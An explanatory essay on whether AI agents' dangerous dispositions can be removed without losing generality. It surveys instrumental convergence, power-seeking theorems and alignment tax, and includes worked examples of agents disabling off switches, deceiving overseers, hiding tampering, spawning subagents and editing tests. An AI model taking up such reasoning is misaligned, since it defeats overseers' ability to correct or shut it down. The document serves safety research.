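# Can general-purpose AI agents be made safe by removing their dangerous dispositions?

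## What would it mean to separate an agent's danger from its generality?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to achieve goals. A generalist agent does this across many kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically trained it to do. AI companies now build generalist agents on top of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers who worry about such agents often trace the danger to a few dispositions, such as seeking power and resisting shutdown. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. It differs from a capability because an agent may be able to copy itself to another computer but have no tendency to do so.

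Separability is the claim that developers can remove an agent's dangerous dispositions while keeping its generality and most of its usefulness. Some researchers accept this claim. Others think the dispositions come with competence at hard tasks, so a developer who removes them will either make the agent worse at its work or see them return in the next, more capable version.

### From language model to agent

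In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Some goals are final, meaning the agent values them for their own sake. Others are instrumental, meaning the agent pursues them because they help with something else. For a cleaning robot, a clean floor might be a final goal and a charged battery an instrumental one.

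*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) follows the International AI Safety Report in defining general-purpose AI as systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, or that people can adapt to do so. General-purpose agents are the systems of this kind that plan and act autonomously, for example by controlling a computer. The definition sets no minimum number of tasks, so generality comes in degrees. It is also distinct from skill. A mediocre assistant that can book a train, repair a spreadsheet and draft a letter is far more general than a chess engine that beats every human. The argument about separability concerns systems that are both highly general and highly skilled.

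A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explains that developers make a model into an agent by wrapping it in a second program, the scaffold, which gives it tools and manages its interaction with the world. Typically, a person states an objective in ordinary language, and the scaffold passes it to the model along with a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes out an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces its next action based on that result. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on time or text. Much of what makes the system an agent is therefore fairly ordinary code around the model, so the same model can be an agent in one product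 and a question-answering service in another.

Current agents are general enough that whether their danger can be separated from their generality is a practical question. METR rates agents by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that an agent should complete half the time. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the result as about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with weaker performance on work that calls for judgement. The figures for everyday work are much lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI 80% of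 the time. Naam's figures use a higher success rate, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's, but even they describe systems that complete real work on their own.

### Reward, policy and utility

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. In a language agent, the situation is the text so far (the objective, earlier actions and their results), and the policy gives each possible next action a probability. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one run.

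Reinforcement learning changes a policy by having the agent attempt a task many times and scoring what happens. A program, a person or another model assigns the scores, called rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more probable. The aim is a high total reward over the whole trajectory. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

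A reward is a signal during training, and the trained agent may not end up valuing what earned it. The scoring may fail to capture what the designers intended, which researchers call misspecification. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to edit the tests. Even when the scoring is right, the agent may learn a different goal that fit the rewards in training but no longer fits them in new situations, which is called misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can easily lead to both.

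A utility function represents an agent's goals by assigning a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always takes an option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an office agent has to finish a report by noon, on a computer with an automatic stop that sometimes halts long jobs. Its utility function assigns 1 to a finished report and 0 to an unfinished one. If the agent starts work with the stop enabled, it has an 80% chance of finishing, so its expected utility is 0.8. If it disables the stop first, its chance of finishing rises to 95% and its expected utility to 0.95. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore disable the stop, even though its utility function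 doesn't reward disabling it or continuing to run. The function depends only on whether the report is finished, so it doesn't penalise disabling the stop either.

How far this applies to real agents depends on how closely they resemble maximisers. Tarsney, who assumes in his own analysis that agents are maximisers, calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". It concerns how an agent acts on its goals and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. A common defence is that agents which violate it expose themselves to sure losses, so enough optimisation would eliminate the violations, but Tarsney is sceptical of this. Nobody writes a utility function into a language agent. Researchers who attribute one to it are modelling its behaviour, and the model may fit well or badly.

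### Four places to intervene

The office agent went wrong because of what it valued combined with how it chose actions, and a designer could change either. A designer could also build something that does not choose actions at all, or change the training that produced the agent.

The designer can change the agent's goals by altering its utility function. Suppose a finished report with the stop disabled is now worth 0.2 instead of 1. Disabling the stop then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, compared with 0.8 for starting work and leaving the stop alone. The agent therefore leaves the stop alone, even though it still maximises expected utility.

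The designer can change how the agent decides by keeping the original utilities and replacing the rule it uses to choose. The agent might consider its options from the most ordinary to the least, and accept the first with an expected utility of at least 0.75. Starting work has an expected utility of 0.8, so the agent accepts it and never considers the stop.

A designer can also build a system that does not pursue goals. Such a system could estimate that one plan has an 80% chance of producing a finished report and another has a 95% chance, then leave the choice to a person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a non-agentic system of this kind, called Scientist AI.

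Finally, the designer can change what training rewards. Every practice run in which the agent touches the stop now scores zero, even if it finishes the report, and over many runs such actions become rarer. This shapes the agent only indirectly. It might come to value a working stop, never consider disabling it, or leave it alone only in situations that resemble practice.

These levels are hard to separate in a language agent, because developers have few ways to change what a model wants or how it decides besides more training and written instructions. The distinction still matters when reading the literature, because a theorem about maximisers concerns an agent's wants and decision rule, and may be of little use in predicting what a given training scheme will produce.

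### What safety costs

When the office agent leaves the stop alone, it finishes 80% of its reports instead of 95%. That loss is a safety tax, which many authors call an alignment tax. *Alignment tax*, a wiki entry on the AI safety and rationality forum LessWrong, defines it as what developers give up by ensuring that a system is aligned (does what its designers intend) instead of building an unaligned one. They may give up time, computing power or performance. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its performance, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. markovial and Dakara, who wrote the entry, expect the tax to fall between these extremes.

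Most measurements of the tax compare benchmark scores before and after safety training. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to define it more exactly. A language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in that space. Training shifts the model's representations by a limited distance. If the safety direction is at right angles to every capability direction, training can make the model safer without changing its capabilities. If the safety direction is entirely a combination of capability directions, any gain in safety reduces some capability.

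The tax rate τ measures where a model falls between these extremes. For one capability at an angle α to the safety direction, τ = cos²α, which runs from 0 (no tax) to 1. The share of the possible safety gain that requires no capability loss is √(1 − τ). At 60 degrees, τ is 0.25 and this share is about 87%. On this account, a moderate overlap between safety and capability reduces the share slightly, and the reduction becomes severe only when the two nearly coincide.

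Young also derives how the tax should change as models grow. Part of the overlap exists because a small model represents many features in few dimensions, and this part shrinks as the model gets larger. The rest reflects a real connection between safety and the task, and remains at any size. A laboratory could therefore plot the tax on each task against model size. A tax that kept falling would suggest an engineering problem, while one that levelled off would suggest a real trade-off. But if a generalist agent's capabilities increase in proportion to the model's dimensions, the crowding does not ease and the tax does not fall.

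All this assumes that safety corresponds to a single direction in the model's internal representations. The evidence Young cites for this comes from work on refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. A tendency to seek power over a long task may not have such a simple representation, so for dangerous dispositions the theory is better used to suggest tests than treated as an established result.

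### Three strengths of the claim

The most optimistic position, cheap separability, is that developers can remove the dangerous dispositions with almost no loss of capability. To support it, researchers would have to compare agents with and without the dispositions on long and unfamiliar tasks, and find no real difference in performance. They would also have to put the treated agents in situations where the old behaviour would be useful, and find that it does not return. Benchmarks for the second test exist. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), for example, varies conditions such as monitoring and whether an honest route to the goal is open, and counts how often agents break instructions by taking an action that is more useful for a goal. A low count alone would not establish cheap separability, since an agent that can do very little will also score low.

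Costly separability is the view that dangerous dispositions can be removed, but only with some loss of performance. The evidence for it would be a loss that persists after engineers have tried to reduce it, yet stays within bounds as the tasks get harder. If this view is correct, a company that skips the safety work gets a better product, at least for a while, so a method that works in the laboratory may go unused.

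The pessimistic view, inseparability, is that dangerous dispositions return whenever the agent is competent enough. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) describes a strong version of this view, that sufficiently advanced systems necessarily develop dangerous values, but argues that whether such values emerge depends on the system's architecture and training. Evidence for inseparability would be that different removal methods all succeed on weaker agents and all fail as competence rises, or a proof that no policy can do well on some class of hard tasks without the dispositions. Showing that power would be useful to most agents is not enough, because, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, it does not follow that they would pursue it.

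Neither extreme is easy to test. A defender of inseparability can always say that a well-behaved agent was not yet competent enough, so the claim has content only if it specifies the level of competence at which dangerous dispositions should appear. The view that these dispositions are easy to remove is hard to test because, as Tarsney argues, if agents tend towards some goal by default, developers can hardly be very confident that training has removed the tendency before they deploy a new agent and give it real opportunities. Intelligence doesn't guarantee harmless goals, and developers can't easily verify in advance that they have instilled the intended ones. Tarsney leaves open whether removing such tendencies reliably will be difficult.

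Each position may also be right about a different range of tasks. Removing dangerous dispositions might not reduce the capability of an agent that works for an hour under supervision, might somewhat reduce that of an agent that runs a project for a month, and might fail for one that manages a company for years. Tests on today's agents mainly provide evidence about the shorter tasks.

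## Which dispositions make a general agent dangerous?

Most lists of dangerous dispositions go back to two papers. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) opens *The Basic AI Drives* with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argues that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for who gets hurt. It does not need a harmful goal to do any of this, because each behaviour helps it play more chess.

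Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". On this definition, a designer might still separate them from the agent by finding a way to counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might hold back. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. If Bostrom is right, removing such a tendency is unlike suppressing an appetite, because the agent has a reason for the behaviour as long as its goal and situation stay the same.

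In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims more generally that an agent which attains certain instrumental values is more likely to achieve its final goal, and that this holds for many different goals and in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. Whether this inference holds for most goals is a further question, and Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the inference needs an account of what promoting a goal means.

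Bostrom's and Omohundro's lists overlap heavily. Bostrom names preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's cognition, improving technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro includes all of these in some form and adds a drive to become a rational economic agent. Bostrom doubts that agents in general would have this drive. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that expects to meet no bookmakers has little reason to make its beliefs consistent.

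### The five convergent goals

An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still running, so it has a reason to preserve itself. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies this reasoning to the chess robot. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it tries to prevent that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It also has a reason to place copies of itself in distant locations, so that losing one matters less. Bostrom notes that a software agent with exact duplicates may care little about any particular copy, because the others can continue its work.

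Keeping its final goals unchanged helps an agent achieve them, because its future self will do more for those goals if it still has them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Omohundro's chess-playing robot would resist a programmer who tried to make it value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. This is dangerous because designers who find a mistake in an agent's goals may be unable to correct it. Agents do sometimes have reason to change their goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes it easier for others to deal with. Omohundro suggests that an agent facing destruction might accept a partial change to its goals. In both cases the agent changes because doing so serves the goals it already has, so designers can't count on it to accept the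 changes they want.

Cognitive enhancement helps with almost any goal because a better reasoner makes better decisions. It could also make an agent more capable than its designers allowed for when they tested their safeguards. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, doubts that prohibiting self-improvement would work. If the operating system blocked the agent's access to its own code, the agent would look for a way around the barrier. If the designers gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build a separate agent to run the improved computations. Bostrom is more guarded about the value of enhancement, because thinking uses resources and an agent with good expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. He expects the incentive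 for enhancement to be very strong when an agent has a fairly unbounded goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

Better technology lets an agent produce more of what it values from the same inputs. This could be a faster algorithm for a software agent or a cheaper material for one that builds things. Omohundro discusses this partly as a drive towards efficiency and welcomes some of it, since it could lead to new methods in solar or fusion energy. The harm depends on how the agent uses the technology. Bostrom describes an unopposed superintelligence that sends self-replicating spacecraft beyond the Solar System and reshapes whatever they reach to suit its goal.

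Resources such as money, computing power, energy and matter are useful for most tasks. The chess robot could spend money on books and tutors and use more computers to run its algorithms. It could get both by robbing banks and breaking into computers, and its goal gives it no reason not to. Bostrom warns against assuming an AI would stop at a modest amount, because once resources become very easy to acquire, even a small benefit justifies the effort. Some goals limit this tendency. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

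Real chess programs do none of these things. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that more computing power would not change this, because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined, which contains only chess moves. This is a good objection to the chess example, and it shows that the argument needs an agent able to plan about the world outside its task. A generalist agent with a command line and a web browser comes much closer to this, because its plans can include its own files, other computers and the people who supervise it. To this extent, generality itself contributes to the danger.

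### Deception, resistance to correction and power

Later writers add dispositions that affect how an agent treats its overseers. One is deception, which *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) defines as deliberately misleading overseers about an AI system's capabilities, intentions or actions to achieve the agent's own goals. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that an agent can deceive simply because it is useful, without any malice, and that it might change its strategy whenever somebody is monitoring it.

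In an exchange on Econlib (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to an agent that wants only to make paperclips. It would want to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, hide its real thoughts from them, and show no sign of conflict until it was almost certain to win. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* applies the same reasoning to any self-preserving AI that is weaker than the humans around it, but adds that such an agent might act early if it knows a new version will soon replace it, even without much confidence in its plan.

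A corrigible agent tolerates or helps human attempts to correct it, change it or switch it off. Self-preservation leads an agent to resist being switched off, and goal preservation leads it to resist changes to what it values. Resistance can also be indirect. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that creates subagents to help with its task, perhaps by running copies of its code on other machines. If its operators shut down the original, the subagents might carry on because they never received the instruction.

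Many authors group these behaviours under power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that power-seeking deserves special attention because a power-seeking agent would try to defeat the people cleaning up the damage it caused. When an ordinary technology fails, the damage may spread, but without any deliberate resistance to the cleanup. An AI that does not seek power may still do a great deal of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows.

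The dispositions can also reinforce one another. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects risks from many earlier publications, describes how a misaligned system might combine several capabilities. It could recognise when nobody is monitoring it, mislead users about its goals, and persuade people to give it resources. It could then use those resources to improve and copy itself, which would make it harder to shut down.

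### Conditions and products

An agent arrives at self-preservation, goal preservation, enhancement, resource acquisition, deception and resistance to correction through means-end reasoning, by working out that they would help it achieve something else. Planning over long periods and having a goal with no upper limit make this reasoning dangerous, because they increase the number of situations in which these behaviors are useful.

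*AI Deception* (2025) describes long-term planning as the ability to maintain goals and choose coherent actions over an extended period. An agent needs this ability to run a month-long project, but also to keep a false story consistent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore lists a short planning horizon among the ways to make an AI less dangerous. An agent that can plan far ahead does not necessarily have long-term goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats undesirable long-term goals as its main concern, but reports that known cases of goal misgeneralisation had not yet produced any. It also suggests that one system might pursue such goals in some deployments and harmless short-term goals in others.

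A goal has no upper limit if the agent can always achieve more of it, as with making as many paperclips as possible. Putting a limit on the goal doesn't necessarily limit the resources the agent uses to pursue it. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It can still use resources to keep checking that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by checking and has no better use for the resources, it will continue.

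The table shows what each disposition or condition depends on, and what a designer would leave in place by removing it alone.

| Disposition or condition | Depends on | What remains after removing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Long planning horizon | Goals and predictions that reach far into the future | Harmful actions that pay off within the shorter horizon |
| Goal with no upper limit | The goal that designers specified or training produced | Reasons to survive and gather resources until the agent has achieved and checked its limited goal |
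| Self-preservation | An unfinished goal, a horizon that extends past the possible shutdown, and no substitute to continue the work | Resource acquisition, goal preservation and deception, perhaps through subagents |
| Goal preservation | A horizon that extends past the possible change of goal | Self-preservation and resource acquisition in pursuit of the current goal |
| Cognitive enhancement and better technology | Tasks on which improvement repays its cost | The other dispositions, at the agent's present level of ability |
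| Resource acquisition | Resources that are worth more to the agent than they cost | Deception and resistance to shutdown, with the resources the agent already has |
| Deceiving overseers | A conflict between the agent's plans and what people would allow, and an ability to predict their reactions | The conflict, which the agent may pursue openly |
| Resisting correction | Self-preservation or goal preservation | A mistaken goal, which the agent pursues until somebody notices and corrects it |

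Removing one dangerous disposition leaves most of the others, because the same conditions produce them. Removing a condition, such as long-term planning, weakens several dispositions at once, but it is also more likely to make the agent less useful. A company that wants an agent to manage a long project cannot easily do without long-term planning.

These dependencies hold only if the agent wants to survive solely as a means to other goals. Bostrom observes that humans seem to value survival for its own sake and that an artificial agent need not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that one might, either because it learned to from human behaviour or because somebody deliberately gave it that goal. Such an agent would still have a reason to resist shutdown even if its horizon were shortened or its task limited.

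### When is it worth disabling the switch?

In Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. This example has the same structure as the office agent and its automatic stop. Changing one detail at a time shows when the robot no longer has an incentive to disable its off switch.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if somebody switches it off first, which has a 10% chance. Disabling the switch removes this risk but takes time and effort that lower the agent's utility by 0.02. Its expected utility is 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it disables it, so an expected-utility maximiser disables it. More generally, it does so whenever the chance of shutdown multiplied by the utility it would lose if shut down (here 0.10) exceeds the utility it loses by disabling the switch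 (here 0.02).

A penalty of 0.10 for tampering reduces the value of disabling the switch to 0.88, so the agent leaves it alone. Any penalty above 0.08 has this effect as long as the other numbers stay the same. If the task is worth 10 instead of 1, leaving the switch alone yields 9 and disabling it yields 9.88, even with the penalty. A penalty chosen using small tasks may therefore fail on large ones.

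The agent may also find a way around the penalty. Suppose the penalty covers only physical tampering, and the agent can persuade its operator not to use the switch, losing 0.05 in the process. Persuasion is then worth 0.95, more than leaving the switch alone. *AI Deception* makes a similar point about the coffee robot, which might mislead its operators to avoid shutdown. The penalty can also fail if it applies only when somebody notices the tampering. If the agent loses 0.10 when caught, and is caught half the time, the expected penalty is 0.05 and disabling the switch is worth 0.93. The agent then disables the switch and has a reason to hide what it did.

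The agent has no incentive to disable its off switch if it has already achieved its goal and knows it. The outcome is then worth 1 whether or not somebody switches it off, and disabling the switch would reduce this to 0.98. Bostrom's paperclip example adds doubt about whether the goal has been achieved. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it has succeeded, and would find and fix any mistake if it kept running. With a 10% chance of being switched off, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995, which is still better than the 0.98 from disabling it. The agent's doubt would justify disabling the switch only if doing so reduced the value by less than 0.005.

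An agent with no upper limit to its goal never reaches this point. If it has 100 tasks left, each worth 1, and a shutdown now would prevent all of them, leaving the switch alone is worth 90 and disabling it is worth 99.98. Even a tampering penalty of 9 would not change its choice. An agent that values survival for its own sake still gains by disabling the switch after finishing a single task. If continuing to run is worth another 0.5 to it, leaving the switch alone is worth 1.45 and disabling it is worth 1.48.

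Finally, suppose the agent is working on a project that lasts several days but cares only about what it achieves in the next hour, which is worth 1. Nobody can use the switch until the evening. A shutdown would end the project, but the agent gives no weight to the lost work, so leaving the switch alone is worth 1 and disabling it is worth 0.98. The horizon must be short enough that the chance of a shutdown before the hour's work is done is below 2%. If the chance is 3%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.97, so the agent disables it. The short horizon also makes the agent worse at the project, because it has no reason to spend any of this hour preparing for tomorrow's work.

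## Would most goals lead a capable agent to seek power?

Bostrom claims that certain instrumental values help with a wide range of final goals, but he doesn't specify how wide the range is or how to measure it. Several researchers have since tried to state the claim precisely enough to prove it. Most of their proofs depend on counting outcomes. If one option can lead to more of the outcomes an agent might want, then that option is best for more of the agent's possible goals.

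### Counting outcomes

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals might model them by drawing a value for each outcome independently from the same distribution. The agent picks the outcome with the highest value. Each outcome is equally likely to be that one, and three of the four require the agent to keep running, so it keeps running with probability 3/4. If running gives it n outcomes to choose from, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

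The same result follows without any random draws. There are 24 ways to assign four fixed values, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and running is better in the other 18. The share is again 3/4, as it would be for any list with a single highest value. Most of the theorems on power-seeking also count arrangements of values, and the count becomes a probability only if we assume that each arrangement is equally likely.

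### The theorem on optimal policies

A real agent makes many choices in a row, and each affects what it can do later. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses Markov decision processes, which consist of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them (sometimes randomly), and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, with later rewards discounted.

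They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. To calculate it, take a distribution of reward functions, work out the best total reward the agent could get from the state under each one, and average the results. The formula subtracts the reward of the starting state, which the agent can't influence, and rescales the total so that it stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1:

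POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, V*(s, γ) is the best total reward the agent could get starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In a shutdown state, the agent stays forever and collects that state's reward, so its power is 1/2. In a room with two places, where the agent can stay in whichever is better, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. If it can stay in only one of the places and can visit the other at most every second step, its power is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

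These figures depend on the distribution. If shutdown is the only state with a reward, shutdown has the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues consider all the permutations of each reward function, meaning all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations support the claim as contradict it.

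The proof works by pairing permutations of the rewards. It assumes that everything the agent could do after turning left has a counterpart after turning right, and that turning right also offers something more. Swapping the rewards of matching states then turns any reward function that makes left strictly better into one that makes right strictly better. Different functions remain different after the swap, so left cannot be strictly better in more permutations than right.

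This result holds at every discount rate, but it requires one branch to contain an exact copy of the other. Turner and colleagues prove a result that applies more widely, for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. Temporary rewards don't affect that average, so only where the agent ends up matters. Under most reward functions, the agent won't settle permanently in any one given state if it has several others to choose from. It therefore avoids shutdown, because it could never leave that state. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a surviving player has thousands of other ways to end up. Survival is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, even though few resemble the game's own scoring.

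The tendency to seek power depends on the agent looking ahead. With a discount factor of 0, the agent compares only the states it could reach in the next step. If each of two choices leads to one such state, and the states' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to make either choice, however many outcomes each one makes reachable later.

The theorem applies to policies that are exactly optimal, in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Even under these conditions, gaining power sometimes requires a detour that is not optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, as they define it, disempowers anyone else.

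### Taking resources from others

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives an earlier model that deals directly with resources. It divides the universe into regions, one of which might contain humans. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and maximises the sum. In some regions it can gain more resources than it uses, as when solar panels generate more energy than it took to make them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in the human region, and the resources there would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

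An agent can care a little about the human region and still take its resources. If the resources would raise the agent's utility elsewhere by 5, and nothing that happens in the region can change its utility by more than 3, the agent takes them. If events in the region could change its utility by as much as 8, the theorem would no longer guarantee that outcome.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If it is indifferent to a region, it usually destroys nearly every digit there. If it values the region, it turns some digits into 1s and destroys almost all the rest. Both results are bad for inhabitants who wanted a particular pattern of digits.

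This model assumes an agent that maximises utility, cares little about the region, and can take resources using few of its own. It doesn't count goals, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely each goal is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that such an agent would trade with humans for as long as it gained more from trade than from force.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

Nobody expects to build an exactly optimal agent for the real world, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from shutdown to survival if, for every setting that leads to shutdown, some rearrangement of that setting leads to survival. If each shutdown setting has n such rearrangements,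 and no two shutdown settings share one, the survival settings outnumber the shutdown settings by at least n to one. In the example with three outcomes on the survival side, n is 3, so again at least 3/4 of the settings lead to survival.

Very simple agents meet this condition, such as one that picks an outcome at random, or one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if it is a 1. Even an agent that always picks the outcome it values least would avoid death in three cases out of four, because its lowest value is equally likely to fall on any of the four outcomes. An agent that chooses death whatever its settings does not meet the condition. An agent can therefore "seek power" in this sense without being good at pursuing anything, because most of the outcomes it could reach require it to be alive.

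The result also depends on whether the agent's settings assign rewards to actions or to the states the agent could end up in. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can begin by moving in one of four directions or jumping. Suppose every action except climbing down is fatal. If the settings assign rewards to actions, most settings lead to death, because four of the five actions are fatal. If they assign rewards to states, most settings lead to survival, because a living player can reach many more states than a dead one.

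Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that the tendency increases with ability. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning system, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it anywhere else. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay in the first room for a key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave if swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally easier to retarget. In their view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 already had an incentive to avoid shutdown but could not learn the complicated actions needed to do so.

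If they are right, generality itself may bring a tendency to seek power, because a general-purpose agent is useful when people can direct it towards many different tasks. But the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards, including many that no user or developer would choose, and the tasks people assign cover only a small part of these. An agent could write reports, make bookings and repair software, and still accept shutdown during any of these tasks.

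### Goals that fit the training data

Training narrows the goals an agent might have. Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), consider the goals that remain. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains their result as follows. The agent has learned some reward function that makes it behave optimally in every state it visited during training. Training does not determine the rewards of unvisited states, and Krakovna and Kramar treat every reward function that fits the training data as equally likely.

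The agent then reaches a new state in which it can shut down or do something else. One of the alternatives leads to a recurrent state, which the agent can keep returning to. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurrent state produces another function that fits the training data equally well, because the agent visited neither state in training. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, this new function makes shutdown the wrong choice. The probability that the agent prefers shutdown is therefore at most one half, and it falls as the number of recurrent states grows.

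Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He imagines someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes and then finds another person's albino snake unattended. The situation is new, but this person won't steal the snake, however many ways there are to misuse it. Thorstad argues that current AI models also learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases. Training is unlikely to produce a reward function that forbids stealing every kind of snake except albino ones, even if that function fits the training data perfectly.

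This is a strong objection to equal probabilities, because a system that applied nothing it had learned to unseen states would be useless at new tasks. But it doesn't settle which goals training favours. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, an earlier paper by Thorstad, describes an agent that generalised from the wrong feature. It learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such failures become rarer as agents grow more capable and train in more varied environments. He also accepts that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, which would leave agents with less to generalise from in those situations.

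Another gap is that trained agents may not pursue the reward functions they were trained on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on several of these theorems but notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. To bridge this gap, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent. If those goals differ less than the rewards do, changing the reward may not retarget the agent.

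### How much power predicts

Tarsney examines how much of the claim holds under weaker assumptions. He models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. It maximises expected utility with a randomly generated utility function. He uses "random" to mean that no outcome is favoured over another in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

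At each point, the agent can bring about any of a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney compares four meanings of "wider", and the table shows what each one implies for a random agent choosing between two positions.

| What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
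| Every lottery the weaker position offers, and at least one more | Is more likely to choose it than the weaker position |
| Every lottery the weaker position offers, with room to change each one in any direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| The weaker position's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and at least one more | Is at least as likely to choose it, but the chances may be equal |
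| The weaker position's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, with room to change each one in any direction | Is more likely to choose it than the weaker position |

Survival usually falls under the first or second row. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which would produce roughly the same lottery as being destroyed, but it also has other options. Free information likewise widens an agent's range of options or leaves it unchanged, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

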